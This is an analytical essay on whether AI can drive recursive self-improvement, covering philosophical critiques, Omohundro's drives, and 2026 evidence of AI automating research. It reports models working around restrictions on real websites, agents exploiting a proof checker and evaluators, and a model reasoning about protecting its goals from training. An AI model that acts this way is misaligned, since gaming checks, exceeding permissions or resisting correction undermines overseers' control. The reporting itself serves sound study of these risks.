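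Roli and colleagues anticipate this reply. They say that the format of a learning system's data and the measure its designers chose for it to improve still fix its view of the world in advance, if only implicitly. A language model can describe new uses for things despite its fixed vocabulary, just as people can in English despite its fixed alphabet. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 strings of twenty words, including a description of every use that anyone could explain in twenty of those words. Nearly all the rest are nonsense, so the difficulty is in finding the good ones, which depends on skill rather than vocabulary.

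The word "implicitly" also makes the claim hard to test. Avida is a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete, and some have evolved into parasites and predators. Roli and colleagues don't count this as real novelty, because the simulation's rules already allowed it. But the laws of physics also allowed people to crack coconuts with engine blocks before anyone thought of trying it. We need a reason why being possible under the rules disqualifies the program's discovery but not the person's.

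Their reason is that organisms keep remaking their own rules as they rebuild themselves, while a program's basic rules stay fixed. That may be so, but this repeats the argument from self-manufacture. The engine block example illustrates that argument well but doesn't independently support it.

Mathematics has already been hard to fit into the distinction between large and small worlds. Roli and colleagues used mathematical discovery as an example of insight that no algorithm can have, citing Andrew Wiles's description of stumbling around dark rooms until he found the light switch. The following year, Jaeger listed long and intricate proofs among the well-defined tasks at which algorithms outperform people. The later position is much easier to defend after the machine proofs of 2026. But if a kind of problem moves from the large world to the small one whenever machines start to solve it, we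 can't use the distinction to predict what they will fail at.

### Evolution had no goal either

The origin of human intelligence is the best counterexample to this line of thought. Natural selection has no goals, defines no problems and doesn't keep itself alive, yet over roughly four billion years it led from single cells to people. So a process without goals can produce human intelligence, and there is no obvious reason why superhuman intelligence should be different.

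The critics answer that evolution has always involved agents. Jaeger and colleagues describe organisms as contributing much to their own evolution. An animal finds a new opportunity and acts on it, the action changes its surroundings, and the changed surroundings offer further opportunities. For example, if a bird starts eating a tougher kind of seed, its descendants benefit from stronger beaks in a way they wouldn't have on the old diet. Selection then preserves stronger beaks, but only after the bird has changed its behaviour.

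Jaeger goes further in the interview with Brain Inspired, arguing that natural selection couldn't have started without a basic kind of agency. He reasons that although bacteria act by habit, some bacterium-like ancestor of ours must once have done something unexpected, or selection would have had nothing new to work on.

The main evidence comes from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce evolution inside computers. In simulations such as Tierra and Avida, the digital creatures become quite sophisticated at first. But according to Roli and colleagues, they always stop growing more complex at some point, as we should expect if open-ended evolution needs real organisms. They argue that evolution required agency to produce intelligence, and that a computer can't reproduce the process because it contains no organisms.

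The failure is real, but it has other possible explanations. The simulated worlds are much smaller and less varied than an ocean, and nobody has run one for anything close to four billion years. Rubin and colleagues cite newer numerical work suggesting that closure causes evolution to keep diversifying, rather than just accompanying it. That work concerns catalytic closure, in which a set of molecules speeds up the formation of its own members. Rubin and colleagues say this falls short of organizational closure and class it as computable, so a computer could have it and the evidence doesn't help the critics.

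The answer also leaves the critics to explain how the first agents arose. If agency had to exist before natural selection, then chemistry without agency must have produced it, and Jaeger accepts that something like this happened. He can fairly say that molecules did this, not algorithms. The counterexample therefore shows that minds can come from a process without goals, but it does not show that the process could run on a computer.

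AI doesn't have to repeat evolution. AI systems start with what organisms have already learned, through text, tools and practice problems, and people keep working with these systems. Jaeger and colleagues are fascinated by a suggestion that living agents and the objects they use can form a larger autonomous system, and insist only that the agency ultimately comes from the living members. An AI company fits this description fairly well. So even if the critics are right about evolution, they haven't ruled out an intelligence explosion that includes people.

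### What machines are and what they can do

Most of the critique is accurate as a description of present machines. Today's AI systems don't build or maintain their own hardware, they have no life to lose, and people set their targets. Some researchers, including Michael Levin and Joshua Bongard, deny there is a sharp boundary between living things and machines. But even if they are right, a language model is much further from making itself than a bacterium is.

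The critique also somewhat weakens the case for brain emulation, which was Chalmers's main reason for thinking human-level AI possible. Chalmers took up a thought experiment from Hans Moravec in which engineers replace the neurons in a brain one at a time with devices that do the same job. Jaeger objects that nobody can write down everything a neuron does. It passes on electrical pulses, maintains itself, and responds to chemicals and neighbouring cells in ways that depend on its history. So nobody could be certain that a replacement was complete. This is a good reason not to trust an emulation to preserve a particular person. It matters less to Chalmers's argument, which would still work if an emulation lost its childhood memories but kept its skill at designing chips.

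The evidence is much weaker for limits on what machines can *do*. Critics often say that life is "non-computable", and Rubin and colleagues helpfully separate three meanings:

- No algorithm can generate the system's behaviour.
- No finite set of axioms can describe the system completely.
- Treating the system as a computer doesn't explain its meaning or autonomy, even if the predictions come out right.

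Only a system whose behaviour no algorithm can generate would directly limit what computers can do. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that organisms are systems of this kind. Matteo Mossio and colleagues replied in 2009 with a computable version of the circular structure Rosen had described. Rubin and colleagues object that this version isn't faithful to Rosen's original and works only if we allow computations that never finish. But computers run such computations all the time, as when a web server is meant to run until somebody switches it off. Rubin and colleagues call their conclusions provisional and don't deny that computers can simulate some aspects of living things.

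Even if some of the things organisms do are beyond any algorithm, a machine might still do better than us at everything that matters for research. Rubin and colleagues treat protein folding as a model case of a non-algorithmic process. They describe the predictions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as statistical approximations that depend on structures found in the laboratory. This is true, but biologists find the approximations accurate enough to use.

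Roli and colleagues compare their result with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths about numbers unproved. Roli and colleagues add that relevant truths like these are very rare in practice and that number theory works fine without them. If the uses that algorithms miss are equally rare, a machine could miss them all and still be the best researcher in the world.

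They also consider the possibility that nobody could tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from real agency by watching it. In that case, they admit, "our argument may be of no practical importance". They reply that organismic agency explains more about living things than the alternatives do. That may be a good reason for biologists to adopt the idea, but an intelligence explosion would require only imitated agency.

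That leaves the prediction that machines will be weakest at noticing problems that nobody has stated, and that more training won't help much. This is useful because it could turn out to be wrong. If a machine found an important problem that no person had thought of, Jaeger could still say that the problem didn't matter to the machine, and he might well be right.

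## Can a machine without a will of its own pursue improvement?

Improving anything difficult takes persistence, because someone has to try thousands of changes and discard most of them. People persist because they want something, such as a result, a salary or a prize. Having a will, in this sense, means wanting things and acting on real motives. Jaeger thinks machines have no motives because they don't make themselves as organisms do. Other critics deny that machines have a will for reasons unrelated to biology, and some of them conclude that we needn't worry about superintelligence at all.

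### Searle's argument about observers

The philosopher John Searle argued in 2014 that superintelligent computers would never rise up against us by themselves, because they would have no motive to. His essay *What Your Computer Can't Know* reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. It distinguishes *observer-independent* facts, such as the height of a mountain, which would be the same if people had never existed, from *observer-relative* facts, such as the value of a banknote, which depends on people treating the paper as money.

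The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The parts of a computer switch between electrical states, and this switching is observer-independent.
2. The switching counts as arithmetic only because people read certain states as numbers. In the example in COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)*, a summary on an educational website, a computer adds 2 and 2 and outputs 4, but the output means nothing until a person interprets it.
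3. So a computer's information, and any intelligence we credit it with, exists only for its observers.
4. A real motive has to exist for the one who has it, whatever observers think, and that requires consciousness.
5. A computer has no consciousness, so it has no real motives.

MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes Searle's conclusion that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". The Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid quotes him joking that he could say his new computer had a better memory than his old ones, but that it wasn't having a Proustian experience of its young days as a box in a Chinese factory.

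Floridi replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that some facts don't belong to either group. Whether something is food depends on the substance and the animal eating it, but sand isn't food just because somebody says so. Floridi thinks information is relational in the same way, since a train timetable needs both the right kind of message and the right kind of reader. Searle answered that all information depends on conscious minds. It is either in somebody's thoughts or in something people can interpret, such as a book or a temperature gauge.

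The temperature gauge shows how little depends on who wins this argument. Only an observer can take the figure 20 on the dial to mean twenty degrees. But if an engineer connects the gauge to a boiler, the room gets warm whether or not anybody reads the dial. Similarly, if a program designs a chip whose transistors switch twice as fast, and a factory makes it, the faster switching is a physical fact, and the next program can run on that chip even if nobody is there to call the process research.

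Searle could fairly answer that a faster chip is an *improvement* only by somebody's standard. That is a reason to think people have to supply the standard, at least at the start, but not that a machine can't meet it.

### A system too complex to copy

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make a more sweeping claim, that no machine will ever equal human intelligence, for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Their book is a second edition with the same core argument as the first, where Landgrebe and Smith (2022) set it out in numbered steps. In simplified form:

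1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to ours.
2. The only way to build one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, we need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So nobody can emulate them, and AGI is impossible.

The same argument applies to the will as to intelligence. If only this complex system can want things, and nobody can copy it, no machine will want anything. Landgrebe and Smith think a machine that could "will" a takeover of human society is as impossible as one more powerful than people. They don't expect engineers ever to build a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow.

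The weather is an example of a complex system. Air, water and heat affect one another at every scale, from a gust round a building to an ocean current, and no region's weather is isolated from its neighbours'. Small errors therefore grow. If an error in the starting measurements doubles every two days, it is about a thousand times as large after twenty days, and measurements twice as accurate would add only two days of useful forecasts. Landgrebe and Smith think any approximate model of a complex system fails in this way. They add that such a system's behaviour can depend on its distant past, and that it keeps behaving in new ways, so no collection of past examples is a representative sample of what it will do next.

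A weather simulation that can't predict the weather twenty days ahead can still produce realistic weather for that day, with rain, fronts and storms. Similarly, an emulated mathematician could be very good at mathematics without saying exactly what the original would have said.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, makes a similar point in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He notes that human intelligence covers a range, and an AGI only has to fall within it. A perfect copy would have to be a copy of a particular person, which AGI researchers aren't trying to make.

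His main objection concerns the word "cannot". It may mean that we don't know how to model complex systems, or that nobody could ever find a way. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, and they compare their claim with the best-known impossibility result in computing, the halting problem. That proof is short enough to give here:

1. Suppose there were a checker that could tell, for any program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever.
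2. Write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.
3. If the checker predicts that the program will stop, it runs for ever. If the checker predicts that it will run for ever, it stops.
4. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

Rapaport finds no proof in Landgrebe and Smith's book that future discoveries couldn't get round this obstacle. He finds a survey of known methods and their failures, and the opinion of great physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, that no sufficiently big breakthrough will come. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. A textbook that Landgrebe and Smith rely on even describes complex systems as algorithmic.

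So Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most a practical impossibility. Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, warns against making much of bare logical possibility. A calculation that would take longer than the life of the universe is logically possible, but nobody is going to finish it. If emulating a brain were like that, Landgrebe and Smith would be right for every practical purpose. Some evidence supports them. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), a reader's review of the first edition, mentions a roundworm with only 302 neurons. Nobody could model its behaviour, even though biologists had mapped all of its neural connections.

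The argument's weak point is its claim that emulation is the only way. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said that we still don't understand feathers, but we can fly. Today's leading AI systems aren't emulations, and their designers never had a model that could predict the brain's behavior.

Landgrebe and Smith rejected this route as well. In the first edition of their book, they said nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. The book came out in August 2022, and ChatGPT followed that November. Chatbots still make some of the mistakes the book describes, such as missing a pun, but Rapaport points out that people do too. Landgrebe and Smith also wrote that mastering language would be *sufficient* for AGI, so the progress of chatbots is particularly awkward for them.

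The Astral Codex Ten reviewer of the book argues that engineers routinely build complex systems they don't fully understand, so intelligent machines may still be possible even if nobody can model such systems well. But without good models, people might never be able to guarantee how those machines behave. A machine like that could do things nobody had chosen, even if it had no will.

### What the loop requires of a machine

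Even if Searle is right that no computer ever wants anything, it isn't clear that this would affect recursive self-improvement. A machine could pursue a goal that somebody gave it by proposing changes to an AI system, testing them and keeping those that help. That takes functional agency, but the machine wouldn't have to care about the goal. Natural selection did something similar without having any goal.

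Searle grants most of what this reply needs. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes a passage in which he says that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess, he says, it doesn't matter whether it is conscious. He makes an exception for malice, because a malicious superintelligence would need a real motive. But neither Good's argument nor Chalmers's requires malice. Designing a better machine, like flying an aeroplane or winning at chess, is something a computer either manages to do or doesn't.

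Computer scientist Bill Hibbard also thinks many of the dangers don't depend on malice. Google went to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe, for reasons that had nothing to do with malice.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence already allowed for this. He defines it, and its fast, collective and high-quality forms, by performance, and MIRI notes that he calls the definition "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. He also makes no assumption about *intentionality*, the property thoughts have of being about something. In a footnote he says that a machine could have true intentionality, contrary to Searle, but he doesn't think his argument depends on it.

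The roboticist Rodney Brooks assumed that a machine needs a will of its own to pursue improvement. He wrote in 2014 that with spectacular luck we might have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years, and that robots using it would be useful tools. Twelve years later, AI has solved a Millennium problem before people have agreed on whether it has the intentionality of a lizard.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who replied to Brooks and others, described the concern as "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He calls a decision high-quality if it can be expected to do well on the objective the designers gave the machine. But the designers may leave things out. If an objective depends on only some of the quantities a machine controls, the machine will often set the others to extreme values.

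For example, suppose a machine has 100 hours of computing time to divide between making its successor faster and checking the successor for faults. If its objective counts only speed, and every extra hour spent on speed adds a little, the best plan is to spend all 100 hours on speed and none on checking. The plan leaves out checking because the designers gave it no weight in the objective, not because the machine has any aversion to it.

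The philosopher Peter Levine supports Searle on this point in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*. He takes the argument to be that computers have no will and are therefore dangerous only if people misuse them, like fires and nuclear reactors. These examples are not very reassuring, because a fire can spread from a fireplace to the whole street without anyone misusing it, and a reactor can melt down when nobody in the building wants it to. Yudkowsky compared an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, which also requires no will.

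Fires and reactors don't plan, however, so the comparison shows only that a runaway process can occur without a will. The functional reply also requires a machine that can plan well enough to do research. Searle doesn't deny that this is possible. Landgrebe and Smith deny it, and so does Jaeger, but their reasons concern machines' abilities, which we can check by observing what machines do.

### Why almost any goal might lead to self-improvement

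The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a machine might try to improve itself without being told to. A machine that plans well enough will find self-improvement useful for almost any goal, because an improvement to its software or hardware helps with everything it does afterwards.

A machine might have only one goal, to prove as many theorems as it can in ten years. At 100 a year, it can expect to prove 1,000. If it could spend the first year rewriting its own code and then work twice as fast, it would prove none in the first year and 200 in each of the other nine, which makes 1,800. If it chooses the plan that yields more theorems, it will rewrite its code. Any increase in speed above about 11 per cent would make the year worthwhile.

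The same reasoning applies if the goal is to make cancer drugs or paper clips instead of proving theorems. The machine doesn't have to value intelligence for its own sake, any more than a driver has to value petrol. Omohundro derived other tendencies in the same way, including acquiring resources, avoiding being switched off and protecting the goal from change. He called them drives, though they result from planning and not from urges like hunger. He expected them to appear unless designers counteracted them.

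The argument fails when time is short or the goal is easy. If the machine had only one year to prove theorems, spending that year on its code would leave no time for proofs. A machine told to make one cup of tea would have little reason to improve itself first, because it could already reach its goal easily.

Protecting the goal can also conflict with self-improvement. Suppose the machine isn't sure that its rewritten self will still aim to prove theorems, and that it will prove none if it doesn't. If the goal survives with probability *p*, rewriting yields 1,800 × *p* theorems on average. That is more than the 1,000 it would prove without rewriting only if *p* is above five ninths, or about 56 per cent. A machine that was good at planning but bad at predicting its own successor would leave its code alone. This would be one of Chalmers's motivational defeaters, and it would come from the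 same reasoning that was supposed to make the machine improve itself.

Genewein and colleagues treat these tendencies as a real, unsolved technical problem. Theorists have described agents that cooperate with correction or are indifferent to interruption, but nobody has yet turned these results into practical guarantees for the most advanced systems. Genewein and colleagues also mention "myopic" AI, which aims only at near-term results. In the theorems' example, this would be like giving the machine a new one-year goal every January, so it would never gain by spending a year on its code.

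### Intelligence without agency, and agency without intelligence

Omohundro's argument applies to machines that make plans, but Genewein and colleagues point out that a very capable machine might not make any. In theory, high intelligence can be separate from agency, as in an "oracle" that answers questions at a superhuman level and pursues no goals of its own.

An oracle could still take part in the loop if researchers kept asking it how to build a better oracle and followed its advice. The researchers would supply the motive, like the company that orders each new system, even if all the ideas came from machines.

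Keeping agency out of an oracle is harder than it sounds. Genewein and colleagues note that a question-answering system in contact with the world is already a limited agent, whose actions are its answers. If its aim is to minimise errors in predicting the future, it has an incentive to make the future more predictable or to steer people towards easy questions. Companies also have an economic reason to turn oracles into agents. Human feedback is slow and expensive, so a company with a capable oracle will be tempted to let it act on its own answers.

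Floridi also separates agency from intelligence, but he thinks machines have agency, in the sense that they act successfully, and no intelligence at all. A dishwasher gets plates clean without doing it the way a person does, and he sees AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess, as a more elaborate case. Part of his explanation is that people have adapted the world to suit machines by filling it with sensors, data and devices, so a machine can replace us there without understanding anything.

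The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they use "intelligence" differently. Genewein and colleagues treat it as a matter of performance, while Floridi thinks it involves understanding. A system that proved any theorem on request would be highly intelligent by DeepMind's standard, though it might hardly be an agent. By Floridi's standard, it would be a very successful agent with zero intelligence, the level he assigns to an abacus.

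Floridi concludes that there will be no singularity. He says intelligent machines are logically possible but "utterly implausible", because nothing in computer science suggests how one might emerge, and adding zeros together still gives zero. He is equally dismissive of people who try to prove that computers can't think. He calls them "AItheists", lists Searle's essay among their works, and considers the dispute a distraction from problems such as climate change.

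His conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, though, if we define the singularity by what machines can do. Floridi holds that machines "can do more and more things better than us" without thinking. If AI research ever becomes one of those things, the loop could run without any understanding. He compares AlphaZero to a pair of knives that sharpen each other, which is close to what Good had in mind. To support his conclusion, he would have to explain why machines could never become better than us at designing machines, and he doesn't do so in the 2022 article.

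He could draw an explanation from his own account of adapted surroundings. Machines do well in settings that people have prepared for them, and research involves working where nobody has done that preparation. But if Patel is right about how much of AI research a computer can check, that field is already well prepared. The machine would still have to choose what to aim for, which was Cindy Wu's objection to him. That is a serious difficulty for the loop, but it would be just as serious for a machine with a will.

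A machine that automates AI research would be far more capable than other machines, even if Floridi might still call it no cleverer than a toaster.

### What machines did in 2026

In 1890 the psychologist William James described a simple way to distinguish pursuing a goal from mere attraction. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if you put a card in the way, they press against it and stay there. If you build a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo finds a way over it. By this test, something pursues a goal if it changes its means to get round an obstacle while keeping the same end.

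Current AI systems sometimes pass this test when their developers would prefer them not to. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

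Groups of AI agents have behaved similarly. Genewein and colleagues describe incidents from 2026 in which agents had a goal, an automatic evaluator and a great deal of computing power. When the usual approaches failed, the agents regularly began to coordinate and look for alternatives, some of which the evaluator's designers had not anticipated.

In a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a fault in the automatic proof checker that made cheating possible, and others copied the trick. But some agents pointed out the cheating to the rest, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. All the agents were taking part in the same exercise, so the task alone doesn't explain why some cheated and others protested.

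Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory, reported something closer to Omohundro's argument. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, and Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

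These reports are good grounds for crediting current systems with functional agency, and with much more of it than a thermostat, which does nothing to get around a cut wire. They show that models can work around obstacles but not how often they do, and a model that works around one obstacle may give up at the next. Still, it is no longer reasonable to say that such machines only carry out steps that somebody wrote for them.

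Whether the models have a will is a separate question. In Anthropic's evaluations and at the simulated conference, people set the tasks, and the models carried them out in surprising ways. An employee who forges a signature to meet a deadline hasn't necessarily acquired a new ambition. The boycott and GLM-5.3's reasoning look more like signs of models with commitments of their own. However, these models learned from human writing that includes stories about whistleblowers and speculation about how an AI might protect its goals, and they could reproduce those patterns without caring about the outcome. A model's written reasoning also isn't always what produced its behaviour.

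There would be stronger evidence that a model had a goal of its own, at least in a functional sense, if it pursued the same goal across unrelated tasks and nobody had given it that goal or rewarded it in training. This wouldn't persuade Searle, who thinks that behaviour can't show a real motive without consciousness behind it. No machine's behaviour could therefore refute his position, but for the same reason his position doesn't help us predict what a machine will do.

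None of these cases involved a model trying to make itself more capable. For now, that goal comes from the people who build models. GLM-5.3's reasoning was about keeping goals the same, which is the part of Omohundro's argument that can count against self-improvement. A model that cares about its goals, or behaves as if it did, might resist training that would improve it.

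## How much of AI's self-improvement still depends on people?

People set the goal of building better AI, but in principle they might contribute almost nothing else. That would come close to technology acting alone on the second reading, in which people don't choose the goals or judge the results along the way. How close AI companies are to this depends on how much of their work people still do.

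Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model learns faster if it gets easy texts before hard ones. Turning that suspicion into a better model takes roughly six steps:

1. Choose the question. Someone has to think the order of the texts is worth studying at all.
2. Design the experiment: which models to train, how to measure difficulty, what to compare.
3. Write the code.
4. Run it, and fix whatever breaks.
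5. Judge the result. A gain of 1 per cent might be real, or luck, or an effect that disappears in larger models.
6. Decide what to build next, which means committing money and chips to a new model that either uses the idea or leaves it out.

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and could keep experiments running for days. It was much weaker at designing and judging experiments, and people still decided what to build.

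### Writing the code and running it

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that went into the company's own software, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The 80 per cent figure, the best known, comes from an essay that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for Anthropic. Engineers there were also shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

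Faster coding alone probably couldn't produce an eightfold rise. If an engineer used to spend half the week coding and the other half reading, talking to colleagues and deciding what to write, and each piece of code still needs as much of that other work, then even instant coding would only double the engineer's output. Commenters made this point under a post by Thomas Kwa of METR. So either AI has sped up the other half of the job too, or engineers now produce a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered to write before. One commenter described something like the latter, saying that when code is easy to produce, a team can try more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as it used to.

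Claude already does better than people when the target is clear. Favaro and Clark describe a fixed test of speeding up training code. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code run about four times as fast. Claude made it run about three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

AI also wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, the company reported in October, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes (Decrypt covered the report in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). The two companies' figures are compatible because they measure different things. If an engineer asks for a change, the AI writes all 500 lines, and the engineer sends it back once with a correction, Anthropic would count the change as written by AI and Google would count it as steered by a human. Google's count is more relevant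 to the second reading, and it leaves roughly one change in eight that needed no human involvement.

The two companies disagreed about the effect. DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. Then, at the end of November, The News International reported an interview (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*) in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both accounts could be right if ideas are getting harder to find and AI's help kept the index rising at its old rate. But DeepMind didn't say that, and Kavukcuoglu may just have been more enthusiastic than the report.

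### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI designs and judges experiments. They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded what the agents wrote. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

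One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to build a detector for when the data in a table no longer resemble a model's usual data, as might happen if a hospital suddenly began treating much older patients. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, rented graphics chips and access to the open web. It could also send its drafts to AI reviewers and revise them.

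| Criterion | Personas | Data in tables | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Clarity | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Significance | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Originality | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Overall | 2 | 1 | 6 |

An overall score of 2 means "reject" and 1 means "strong reject".

The agents were good at the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the team, since nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Their first ideas were good too, and the graders recognised them as similar to their own early approaches. Things went wrong when those ideas ran into trouble:

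- *Poor judgement.* The agents tested ideas on small collections of data that they had made up or picked by hand, then presented the failures as findings. After a few signals didn't work, the agent on the table question concluded that no signal of that kind could. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap".
- *Uncreative repairs.* The AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less.
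- *No fresh starts.* The agent on the persona question planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other agent gave up on six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never tried a seventh, with more than four days left.
- *Unspent resources.* Both agents finished with over half of their model budget left.
- *Forgotten instructions.* Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, for which the conference would have rejected them without review.

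Knowing more about machine learning wouldn't have helped the agents much with any of this. They mostly lacked the judgment to tell when work is good enough and what to do when it isn't. A doctoral student with four days left and six failed ideas would normally take a break and then come up with another.

Two papers is a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But they repeated the table question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures. Unlike the original agent, this one spent its money too fast, using up its $3,000 in just over two days. *Into the Unknown* (2026) found one similar failure when it set nine leading agents to work on open follow-up questions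 from fifteen papers with no time limit. In early runs, the agents often ended the session without a complete submission.

The age of the models is a bigger problem. Opus 4.8 wasn't Anthropic's strongest model even in the summer. Fable 5 was stronger, but the team couldn't test it because Anthropic had restricted that model's abilities in frontier AI research. Models have improved since, and the companies have better unreleased ones. So the study is good evidence of what an outsider could get from an AI working as a researcher in mid-2026, but weaker evidence of what Anthropic could get.

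METR had closer access when it tested an early version of another strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, on a machine-learning problem with no published solution. According to *METR*, a page of notes on that test, Mythos rediscovered four of the five key insights, while the older Opus 4.6 found two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to do the same. But Mythos had the familiar weaknesses of judging ideas poorly, testing its hypotheses too little and drawing overconfident conclusions.

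### Choosing the question and deciding what to build

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a question, but agents can also come up with their own. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), people wrote one or two sentences setting the research area. A coding agent then repeatedly thought of a question, investigated it and revised the resulting paper, with no further research input from people. In trial runs, changing those initial sentences changed the kind of research the agent produced. AI reviewers rated its five papers as acceptable or borderline for a workshop and below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody checked those ratings against human decisions.

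So a machine can choose a question but has trouble choosing an important one. METR's researchers had the same complaint about the evaluations that models designed for them.

Anthropic has tried to measure how well Claude chooses what to do next in the middle of a project. It compared next steps that Claude suggested with the ones people took, and Claude's were judged better in a fair number of cases. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Maker's Code* mentions that the judge was another Claude model. A Claude judge may well prefer the sort of step Claude would suggest, so the result is interesting but not strong evidence. Following both suggestions and comparing the results would have given much stronger evidence.

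There is no sign that any leading company has let AI decide what to build. Favaro and Clark accept that people still set the goals, while Claude supplies more and more of the method. METR learned from interviews at Anthropic that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life", early hints that such contributions could come soon.

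### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

AI might do most of the coding and still do little to speed up model improvement, if coding was never what limited progress. METR investigated this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

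METR's conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The yardstick is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. The main figures are:

- *1.9 times.* This is how fast the scores have risen since October 2025 compared with the earlier period. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.
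- *1.1 to 2.9 times.* This is the range METR gets from other ways of doing the analysis.
- *1.4 times.* This is the estimate when METR includes models from all developers.
- *About 80 per cent.* This is METR's guess at how much of the current acceleration is due to AI.

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. With public models only, one could still argue for that view.

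The 80 per cent is AI's share of the *acceleration*, so most of the progress could still come from elsewhere. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI accounts for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without that contribution, Anthropic would still be going at almost 1.2 times its old pace. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a part in late 2025.

#### How hard AI must be working

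Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work that researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in this project and hadn't seen the unredacted report.)

Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose each contributes 1 unit of progress a year. To double the total from 2 to 4 without faster growth in computing power, better methods have to contribute 3, so researchers have to find them up to three times as fast. Finding methods takes experiments as well as thought. If the two matter equally, and the supply of chips for experiments grows only as fast as before, tripling the output takes about nine times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace. Cotra's very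 uncertain estimate is that research labour would have to increase tenfold, as if every researcher had ten days to work for every day that passed.

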